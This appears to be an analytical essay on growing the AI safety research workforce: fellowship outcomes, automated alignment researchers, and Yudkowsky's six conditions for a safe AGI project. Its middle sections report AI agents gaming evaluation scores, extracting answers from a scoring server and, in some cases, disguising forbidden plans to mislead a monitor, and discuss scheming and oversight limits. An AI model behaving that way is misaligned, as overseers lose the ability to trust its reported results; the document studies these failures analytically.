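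Training programmes probably teach less when they offer less mentoring. When MATS surveyed its early alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value. The least helpful mentors generally had little time or little mentoring experience. Money seems to matter less, since 30% of the alumni would have attended without a stipend.

### Do the alumni owe their careers to the programme?

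In early 2026 MATS advertised that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Its newest figure is 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The newer figure includes people who had less time to find a job, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the programme has become worse.

Other programmes report similar results. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company to do so. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a count of near 80% across several fellowships, but warns against relying on it because the person counting judged by eye who worked in AI safety. Short or remote programmes may do considerably worse.

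These percentages don't measure a programme's counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with not running it. MATS picks 120 people from 2,200 for their research ability and interest in the subject, so many would have gone into AI safety anyway. If 75 of 100 fellows work in the field, and 60 of the 100 would have done so without MATS, the programme added 15 researchers. If only 20 would have done so, it added 55.

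BlueDot's early course, which admitted 342 people in 2022, may have created anywhere from fewer than 20 new AI safety careers to about 105. About 18 of those admitted already worked on AI safety, and some time later 123 did. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted such a career when they applied, and the organisers claimed only that the course had helped these people find useful work sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career, and the organisers believed most of them would not be in the field without the course.

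In 2024, MATS tried to measure its effect by surveying alumni of its first four programmes. MATS reported that 78% of the 72 who replied were doing alignment research. That includes the 29% of respondents who worked independently, so fewer than half had a job or an internship in the field. Only 46% of the alumni surveyed replied, so the true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

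The survey also found that 68% of respondents had published something on alignment during or since the programme, most often a post on the forum LessWrong. In 78% of cases, alumni said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak word, and people who have just spent months on a programme are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Only 8% said MATS had made the publication much better.

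In a later survey, in 2025, 123 alumni said how MATS had helped them: 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

A programme that makes a fellow more skilled adds to what the field can do. A better CV or reference helps the fellow win a job, but if the employer has only one post, another candidate misses out. The field still gains if the CV or reference helps the employer choose better, but by much less than it would from one extra researcher.

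An average also doesn't show the effect of a few founders. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded safety start-ups, and one of these founders told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo tests AI models for deception and is one of the assessors OpenAI has let into the company. A single organisation like this may matter more than dozens of placements, and it also employs people. But founders are often confident people who would have started an organisation without the programme.

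A better test would compare fellows with similar applicants who just missed a place. MATS's mentors already rank applicants and keep a waiting list. When a mentor can't choose between several people, MATS could draw lots and follow both groups for some years. The test would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 75% of one group and 60% of the other were working in the field. At MATS's present size, this would take several cohorts. Some of the applicants who lost the draw would join Astra or another fellowship, so the test would measure the benefit of MATS over the alternatives rather than over no training.

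The researchers should also measure more than employment. Reviewers could judge each person's later work without knowing who had been a fellow. Since the field is short of supervisors, the most useful measure would be how many people in each group were leading their own research or supervising others four or five years later. MATS's early alumni finished about that long ago, so a first count is already possible.

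### Looking for people who are already senior

If juniors take years to become supervisors, a programme might do better to retrain people who have already led research in another field. In late 2026 Anthropic opened applications for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very senior engineers. Residents need no background in machine learning. They work with a mentor for six weeks, three months or six months, and are paid at a rate of $350,000–500,000 a year. Anthropic says that AI research increasingly depends on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields are often already good at this.

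Yudkowsky, by contrast, doubted that famous geniuses from other fields could do alignment. The residency could provide some evidence on this disagreement, but only if Anthropic reports what its residents go on to do. The programme will be very selective and have unusually good mentors, so its success would not show that an ordinary organisation could retrain professors.

MATS has started a longer residency for people with their own research agenda. According to Larkin, it lasts 6–24 months, pays $155,000–285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people a year. If half of those 30 became able to supervise, the field would gain 15 supervisors a year. That is about a quarter of the 60 juniors whom 120 seniors could take on under the strict assumptions above, but the new supervisors would be ready within two years instead of four.

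Experienced people find the existing routes into AI safety difficult. In interviews in 2026, professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Research fellowships select for research skill, so they don't help much with management and operations jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that new programmes would still be worth starting if they attracted senior people or trained people for the jobs employers can't fill.

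A developer could also hire whole teams. *How much technical talent is there?*, which appeared in March 2026 with funding from Coefficient Giving, looked for researchers in technology consulting firms. It screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services and together employed about 3.27 million people. It scored samples of employees' LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, then used a statistical model to estimate how many of the 3.27 million had real research skill in machine learning. The central estimate was 1,121, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval of 252–3,165.

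The interval is wide partly because these people are so rare. On a set of profiles that human reviewers had rated, the classifier recognised 79% of the skilled people and correctly rejected 92.6% of the others. At those rates, labelling all 3.27 million employees would have found about 890 of the 1,121 skilled people and wrongly picked out some 240,000 others. The final estimate therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how common such people are in each kind of firm. Under the same assumptions, the method found nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which the study calls implausibly low.

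Half of the estimated researchers work for small and medium firms, those with fewer than 1,000 employees. A developer would do better to look for the right small firm, or the right department of a large one, than to contract with the best-known firm.

The authors also approached 97 firms, including many from outside the 403, and eight completed a three-day trial in the summer of 2025. Each firm had to extend a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that it worked in stages, and add the result to the existing test code. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, and two more earned a conditional one. The success rate of five in eight could easily be very different elsewhere, because the sample was small and all eight firms had chosen to apply. The trial still shows that some consultants can do demanding safety engineering at short notice.

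AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30–40% on the same task. Far more capable agents have replaced both, so these scores are no longer evidence that a developer needs consultants for such work.

Even the best firms wanted what the study calls a "vision holder", a senior alignment researcher who sets the work's goals and takes responsibility for its direction. In MATS's terms, the consultants are iterators who need a connector. Hiring them would let a senior researcher get more done, because skilled engineers need less help than beginners. However, the smaller firms said they had little spare capacity.

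### Does training safety researchers speed up dangerous AI?

Some people in the field fear that this training does harm. It gives developers staff, ideas and a reputation for responsibility, which may help them build powerful systems sooner. In 2023 Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace closed a shared office for alignment researchers in Berkeley, partly because they had come to doubt that helping the field grow was good for the world. Yudkowsky had warned insistently about AGI, but Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that same year that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

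Even a small acceleration could matter if Soares is right that alignment contains long steps that extra researchers cannot shorten.

Few MATS alumni describe their job as making AI more capable, but that label is unreliable. In the programme's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) chose it, and late replies brought the number to three. MATS reports that two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one combined it with alignment, and that the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety. People who work on a developer's safety team generally don't choose the label.

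By a rough count, about 4.5% of alumni from nine fellowships, or 30 people, worked at leading developers outside the safety teams. Olson estimates that four of these developers have 11,000 employees, a number that 30 people would increase by 0.27%. If speed grows with the square root of the number of staff, as in the earlier illustration, they would make the developers about 0.14% faster, and a system due in five years would arrive two or three days sooner.

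This calculation treats alumni as average employees, but many of the 11,000 employees work in sales or administration, and fellowships choose unusually able researchers. The true effect could therefore be several times larger, though still a matter of weeks at most unless a few alumni proved decisive. People who believe that rare talent decides the outcome should take that possibility seriously, because rare talent would matter as much for building AI as for aligning it.

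Ideas may matter more than staff. Christiano helped develop training on human feedback as a step towards alignment, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd discussed in an interview how blurred the line between safety and capabilities work has become. The reply is that developers had strong commercial reasons to find such a method anyway, so alignment researchers probably advanced it by only months or a few years. Someone who accepts Soares's argument would still consider that harmful, while someone who thinks most alignment research needs capable models to study may even see it as a benefit.

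The objection is stronger against programmes that developers run themselves. In a notice with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic described its fellowship as a way to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". By June, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) described projects in safety, security and machine learning. A September careers notice, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems. Engineers use reinforcement learning to make models safer as well as more capable, but performance work mostly makes them cheaper to train and run. Funders and applicants can therefore no longer assume that every Anthropic fellow works on safety.

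Alumni counts don't measure how hiring fellows affects a developer's reputation. A developer with a respected safety team may find it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, reassure governments and raise money. Supporters of these placements answer that the same team can find dangerous flaws, delay a release or warn outsiders, none of which it could do if careful people refused to work there. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether managers listen to the team, which the programmes can't control once their fellows take the job.

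## Can AI systems do the research instead?

If the field cannot produce senior researchers fast enough, AI systems might do their work. Several developers plan to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments largely by itself. Once the agent was about as good as a human researcher and the developers had reason to trust it, they would run many copies to work out how to align more capable systems.

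### The plan since 2023

OpenAI adopted this plan publicly in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and solve the main technical problems within four years, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. It needed a training method that would work where people could not judge a model's answers, and ways to check the resulting model. It would then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued the plan.

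In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks this is much easier because researchers can understand the work of a model at their own level in their own field. He reasons that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with the same ability can too.

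Leike thought such a model was close. During 2025, Claude had taken over nearly all the coding for Anthropic's alignment research and most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models did in tests. It had also passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview. In an informal poll that November, the team's managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 90 people with the tools can do the work of 100 without them, the tools raise each person's output by about 11%; if 75 people can, they raise it by about 33%. The tools were useful but far from replacing the staff. Models have improved a great deal since then.

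He admits that models might continue to lack research taste. Developers could then let them try many ideas, including bad ones, keep the most interesting results and have other copies replicate them. He adds that decisions about taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating everything else would still be a large gain. The size of that gain depends on how much time those decisions actually take. If they take 5% of a project's time and AI reduces the rest to almost nothing, the project goes about 20 times faster, but if they take 20%, it goes only about five times faster. In either case, people would then spend nearly all their time on judgement.

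### Why human researchers might be too slow

Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for using AI to do safety research in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Developers are automating the work that makes AI more capable. If safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", Carlsmith expects it to fall behind unless very little of it is needed. If automation made capabilities research ten times faster, five years of progress would take six months, and a human safety team would have only those six months to prepare for it. Hiring more people would not help much with steps that must be done in order.

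Carlsmith also argues that having AI systems do the research is at least as likely to work as leaving everything to people. Building an automated researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the researcher first and then have its help. People might also manage to build the researcher even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith used to ask how hard alignment would be for humans alone, but now thinks this was the wrong question.

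Either route could still fail. A model might secretly pursue its own aims, which researchers call scheming, and sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work for a model to learn from. Even a developer with an excellent automated researcher might give it too little time or computing power. If no amount of research at the level of the best humans is enough, the options Carlsmith sees are never building a superintelligence or first finding ways to enhance human researchers.

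He does expect that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. So some developer would probably have a capable enough model before it was too late. The difficulty would be getting honest, good work out of it, which depends on whether people can tell good work from bad.

Some research is easy to judge because a number goes up or down. Much alignment research is like ordinary science, in which people can run an experiment and repeat it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating both kinds. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can judge mostly by thinking about the arguments, and where alignment researchers already disagree about which work is good. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work.

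### Nine agents and one measurable problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of the first part of this plan on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had introduced. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this in advance, researchers use a setup in which a weak model stands in for the people and a stronger model stands in for the superhuman AI. The weak model, or teacher, labels training examples with some mistakes, and the strong model, or student, learns from those labels. Ideally the student uses what it learned in earlier training to do better than its teacher, instead of copying the mistakes.

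Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the student has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

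In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap.

Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weight of some training examples, and left the rest to the agents. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

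When all nine agents began without the different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They still recovered a little under 0.7 of the gap, almost three times as much as the two researchers had. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse because it stopped them from trying an idea in a small test before running a full experiment.

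The comparison with the two researchers is less one-sided than it looks from the scores. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's researchers paid human experts in a later study, their time would have cost about $16,800, nearly as much as the agents. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' clearest advantage is that a developer with enough computing power can start many more of them at any time.

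### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents' success came from cheating. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs against tests and used the results.

Agents also exploited the scoring. They trained the same method many times with different random settings and kept the version that happened to score highest. They also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic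 disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is, because the agents could check their score as often as they liked. Its results on new tasks are better evidence. Without further changes to its design, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human result. The second method the researchers tried recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

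The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may not have been tested. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They also acknowledge that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

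### Ten alignment failures

A second study, in August 2026, tested agents on problems closer to the work of a developer's safety staff. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user, power-seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small open model that showed the behaviour and asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train the model out of it.

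Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, the automated researchers, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results as they went. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. Each had to finish its paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

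Three to five public tests measured each failure. The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

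For all ten failures, the leading method also improved on the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then ran automated audits of the kind Leike had described, using newly invented situations, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. These audit results are stronger evidence than a high test score alone, because Anthropic had found earlier in the year that training on dilemmas like those in a test could raise the score without improving results on separate audits. In the August study, the agents' methods also failed to generalise when the agents optimised for only one test.

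The claim that the methods preserved the models' other abilities is less well supported. All ten trained models became worse at following exact instructions, five of them by 9.5–12 points. The study's check could only detect drops larger than about 11–13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but could have missed smaller losses that still matter.

### The comparison with experienced researchers

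To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

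But unlike the people, the agents could test an idea, see the result and try again, so the researchers don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only in random measurement error, the top one would look more than two and a half standard errors better than it was. And people at leading developers, with more time and better equipment, might have had better ideas.

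More surprisingly, 30 further runs in which the agents started from a human idea went about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. For problems like these, an experienced person's suggestion seems to add little to what an agent can find in the literature.

But the literature itself was valuable. In a single trial on flattery, removing the initial survey reduced the share of the distance closed from 29% to 21%. The agents also relied heavily on known methods. On flattery, 98% of their proposals followed an approach from a 2023 paper. They were quick, cheap and thorough at adapting published ideas, which is most of an iterator's work.

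The August agents cheated less often than those in April, or at least less successfully. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by repeating runs to get a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported for the ten failures came from these attempts.

In a more realistic trial in the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 got the model to a score of 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a better result than April's trial on a production model, although Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

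### Errors that nobody notices

Both experiments had a score that could show whether an idea worked. The main objection to the plan concerns research that has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

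In one scenario, each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. At every step, the developer needs an accurate estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply, because they can't measure this chance by giving the model an opportunity to do serious harm.

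The paper calls such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Most nineteenth-century physicists made this kind of error when they believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected them. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it may release the model before anyone finds the mistake.

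Human researchers would face the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. Many agents can produce more work than people have time to check, and agents may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

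Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes it difficult to add up their evidence. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten studies each make it twice as likely that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore show nothing:

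0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

The chance of scheming is now about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, although no individual study contained an error. An eleventh study that relied on the same assumption would hardly help.

A reader of Leike's essay added that people could not keep judgement for themselves as a separate stage, because an agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot, which cases to leave out and which odd results to mention. People would have to check the whole process to be sure of catching a mistake, so the agents would save them little time.

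### Can developers train agents to judge well?

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches. A developer could train agents on similar tasks whose answers people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over. The developer would need a good theory of when skills carry over, because it could not test directly whether they had. The developer could also break a hard question into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate and asking a person to judge only the point they disagree on. Existing versions of this method, known as scalable oversight, assume that people can judge the smaller questions correctly and don't show how to combine answers that may share an error.

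Leike concedes part of the objection. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks that have no clear answers, and made little progress. But he thinks researchers have already made many areas of alignment measurable. For others, he thinks they could write detailed marking schemes and improve them whenever agents found a way to cheat. He also expects people to be able to follow the work of a model about as capable as they are. The April experiment partly supports him. The researchers didn't foresee how the agents would cheat, but they detected cheating and could understand the methods.

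Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other fields have the same problem. Companies that want AI to do science or run a business also need to know whether its work is good, so they will spend a lot on finding out. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in those fields usually matter less than in alignment.

Developers can test some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a finished research project that is too recent to have been in their training data, and seeing whether the agents reach the right conclusions. In another test, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would try to find them with AI help. If these reviewers missed most of the errors, the developer would have good reason not to rely on their approval of an agent's work.

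### Would there be a solution to hand over?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks of safety more as practical work that continues as people build and use each new system. He does not expect it to come from a single insight that an "AI scientist" could discover and hand to its developer. He also doubts that there will be a period when AI is good enough to solve the problem but the world does not yet need the solution.

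The first point is a good argument against waiting for a machine genius, but Leike's plan doesn't depend on one. He expects the automated researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models. The August agents did the kind of practical work that Barak has in mind. Someone who believes, like Yudkowsky, that alignment needs a rare insight will find those results less reassuring.

The second point is harder to answer. Carlsmith counts a lack of time among the most serious ways the plan could fail, and says he has no clever response except to make time by slowing capabilities work. Developers may also assign automated researchers to capabilities work instead of safety. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (KSL). Of the computing power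 used by AI agents for that research, about 12% went to safety. These figures probably understate safety's share of the work, since Anthropic classed research as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, and safety research often needs less computing power. They still suggest that most of the extra labour from automation goes to making models more capable.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

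Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It published the figure that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure covers all AI research at the company, not just alignment.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. Separate copies of Claude then graded the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement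 to full autonomy. AI counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. The copies rated more than 90% of the work as at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none as fully autonomous.

So Claude was judging its own contribution. If it tends to overrate that contribution, separate copies will probably make the same error. A steady bias would distort the trend less than the level, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss easily. But "leading" 26% of the work does not mean that research goes 26% faster, because people may spend the time they save on checking, or the remaining work may limit the overall pace.

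In an outside assessment, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the speedup to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

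OpenAI reports similar progress in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

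### Which human skills become scarcer?

AI is replacing the research skills whose results are easiest to check. Agents write research code, tune methods, search the literature and run experiments. On a test of reproducing published research, AI systems improved from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A developer that lacks people for these jobs can increasingly buy computing power instead.

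AI systems may develop research taste next, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic showed models the records of real research sessions up to a difficult point and asked for the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a success rate of 64% in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* adds that the researcher in each session then took a wrong turn. This favours the model, because the test leaves out the occasions when the researcher chose well. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to decide which problems matter most.

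Wen and colleagues question whether taste is necessary, since agents can try so many ideas that some will work. That is plausible when a reliable score separates good ideas from bad, but without one, more ideas only give people more to judge.

This raises the value of people who can design a test that is hard to cheat, notice a failure that no existing test measures, and judge how much a set of results proves. Their attention is already scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well the automated checks choose those 50.

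These skills are close to the security mindset that Yudkowsky wanted, but they don't all have to belong to one exceptional person. Many researchers outside Anthropic built the public tests that the August agents used, and did so before the agents existed. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. A developer that expects to rely on automated researchers therefore has good reason to start paying people to write tests years before it hands over the work.

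## What must a developer have in place besides researchers?

Good researchers and tests protect people only if the developer acts on what they find. Managers can overrule a warning, a thief can copy the model, and a competitor can release a more dangerous one first. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, the 2017 document in which he demands an alignment mindset, Yudkowsky tried to list everything a developer would need. He wrote it for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI tried several times to revise it, then published it nearly unchanged.

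### Yudkowsky's six conditions

For each condition, Yudkowsky described several levels of performance. The lowest is "token", and "adequate" is the level he thought a project needs.

| Condition | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in charge opposes the whole idea of alignment | Everyone in command, including the full board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
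| Research closure | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep some work secret | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and people see only what they need for their work |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Even a major government couldn't quietly steal the system without unusual effort |
| Common-good commitment | Leaders say vague things about democracy and sharing the benefits | Leaders commit explicitly to humanity's long-run interests and put avoiding harm first |
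| Alignment mindset | A few leaders vaguely understand that AI doesn't automatically obey | The technical lead can invent new safety measures and has the power to impose them |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over every competitor |

Some requirements are stricter than the table suggests. Adequate security includes government-style screening for secret work for all staff, and running the AI on guarded computers with no outside connection. An adequate board would not object to the technical leaders having a way to erase the system in case the board suddenly decided to publish it.

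Yudkowsky's reasons depend on how he expected the first AGI to arrive. He thought that for at least a year, its makers would not be able to use it safely to stop anyone else from destroying the world with another AGI, which was the one job he considered essential. He also thought that during that time, anyone who had the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and cause a catastrophe at once.

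A leak during that year would be fatal, so the project needs secrecy and protection from spies. Leaked ideas could be nearly as bad as leaked code. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who had the ideas could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. The project also needs a lead of more than a year, or a less careful competitor will finish first.

The leaders' motives matter because of the power they would gain. Whoever ran the first AGI would have to keep stopping others from building dangerous ones, and could therefore veto almost any later use of the technology. If nobody on the project had an alignment mindset, the other five conditions would only protect a system that would itself cause the disaster.

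A project therefore fails if it lacks any of the six. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mergers. If a group that screens its staff joins one that doesn't, the combined project includes unscreened staff.

Some invented numbers show what this means for a developer's priorities. A project with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition has about a 26% chance of meeting all six:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

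If a developer raised its chance of meeting five of the six conditions to 95% but let the sixth fall to 10%, its chance of meeting all six would be only about 8%, assuming the conditions are independent. They are not really independent, since trustworthy leaders are more likely to pay for good security, but a developer still gains most by working on whatever it does worst.

In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI was adequate, but that DeepMind was closer. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six conditions.

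### Weaknesses of the list

The requirement for a two-year lead no longer fits the industry. Yudkowsky imagined one project far ahead of the rest, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now compete closely. A pessimist could conclude that no developer will ever be adequate, while someone more hopeful might replace the lead with an agreement among competitors that gives all of them time.

The dangerous year is also an assumption. If AI becomes more capable gradually, as Christiano expects, other developers will match a stolen model within months. Theft would still be serious, because the thief could remove the safeguards and everyone would have less time to prepare, but a single leak might not decide the outcome.

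A deeper problem is that none of the six conditions requires an outsider to check the other five. If a project keeps its research secret, the public has only its leaders' word that they are trustworthy and that the AI is safe. Yudkowsky left outsiders out because he thought any government able to provide military-grade security would probably fail the conditions on command and common-good commitment, and that asking for its help could make things worse. But Bensinger thought people should generally be able to know whether a project was adequate, so that they could put their efforts into the right one. It is hard to see how they could know without an independent check.

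Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A reader of the document pointed out that researchers can resign and use what they learned at a competitor. Another noted that government clearances mainly screen out likely spies and don't show whether someone is good at keeping secrets. He thought organisations could teach and test that skill, for example by offering an employee a bonus for getting confidential information out of a colleague in another section.

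The alignment condition depends heavily on Yudkowsky's own judgement. He wrote that, in the world as it was, meeting it essentially meant trusting him or Nate Soares. Apart from himself, he named only Christiano as someone who had seriously tried to plan for the whole problem. He had no instructions that anyone could follow to improve, which he called the real killer. A developer that disagrees with Yudkowsky therefore can't show that it meets the condition.

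The remaining items are easier to check. An inspector could find out whether the computers are isolated, whether staff have passed screening and who can overrule whom. The inspector could also check the written list of safety assumptions that the alignment condition requires.

### High-reliability engineering

Engineers who build things that must work the first time have a less personal method. They specify exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters. They learn how it works well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they can't reproduce, then run many different tests and compare the results with their predictions. If the two differ, there is something they had not understood. For example, the makers of an instrument for NASA's Parker Solar Probe could expose it to heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere.

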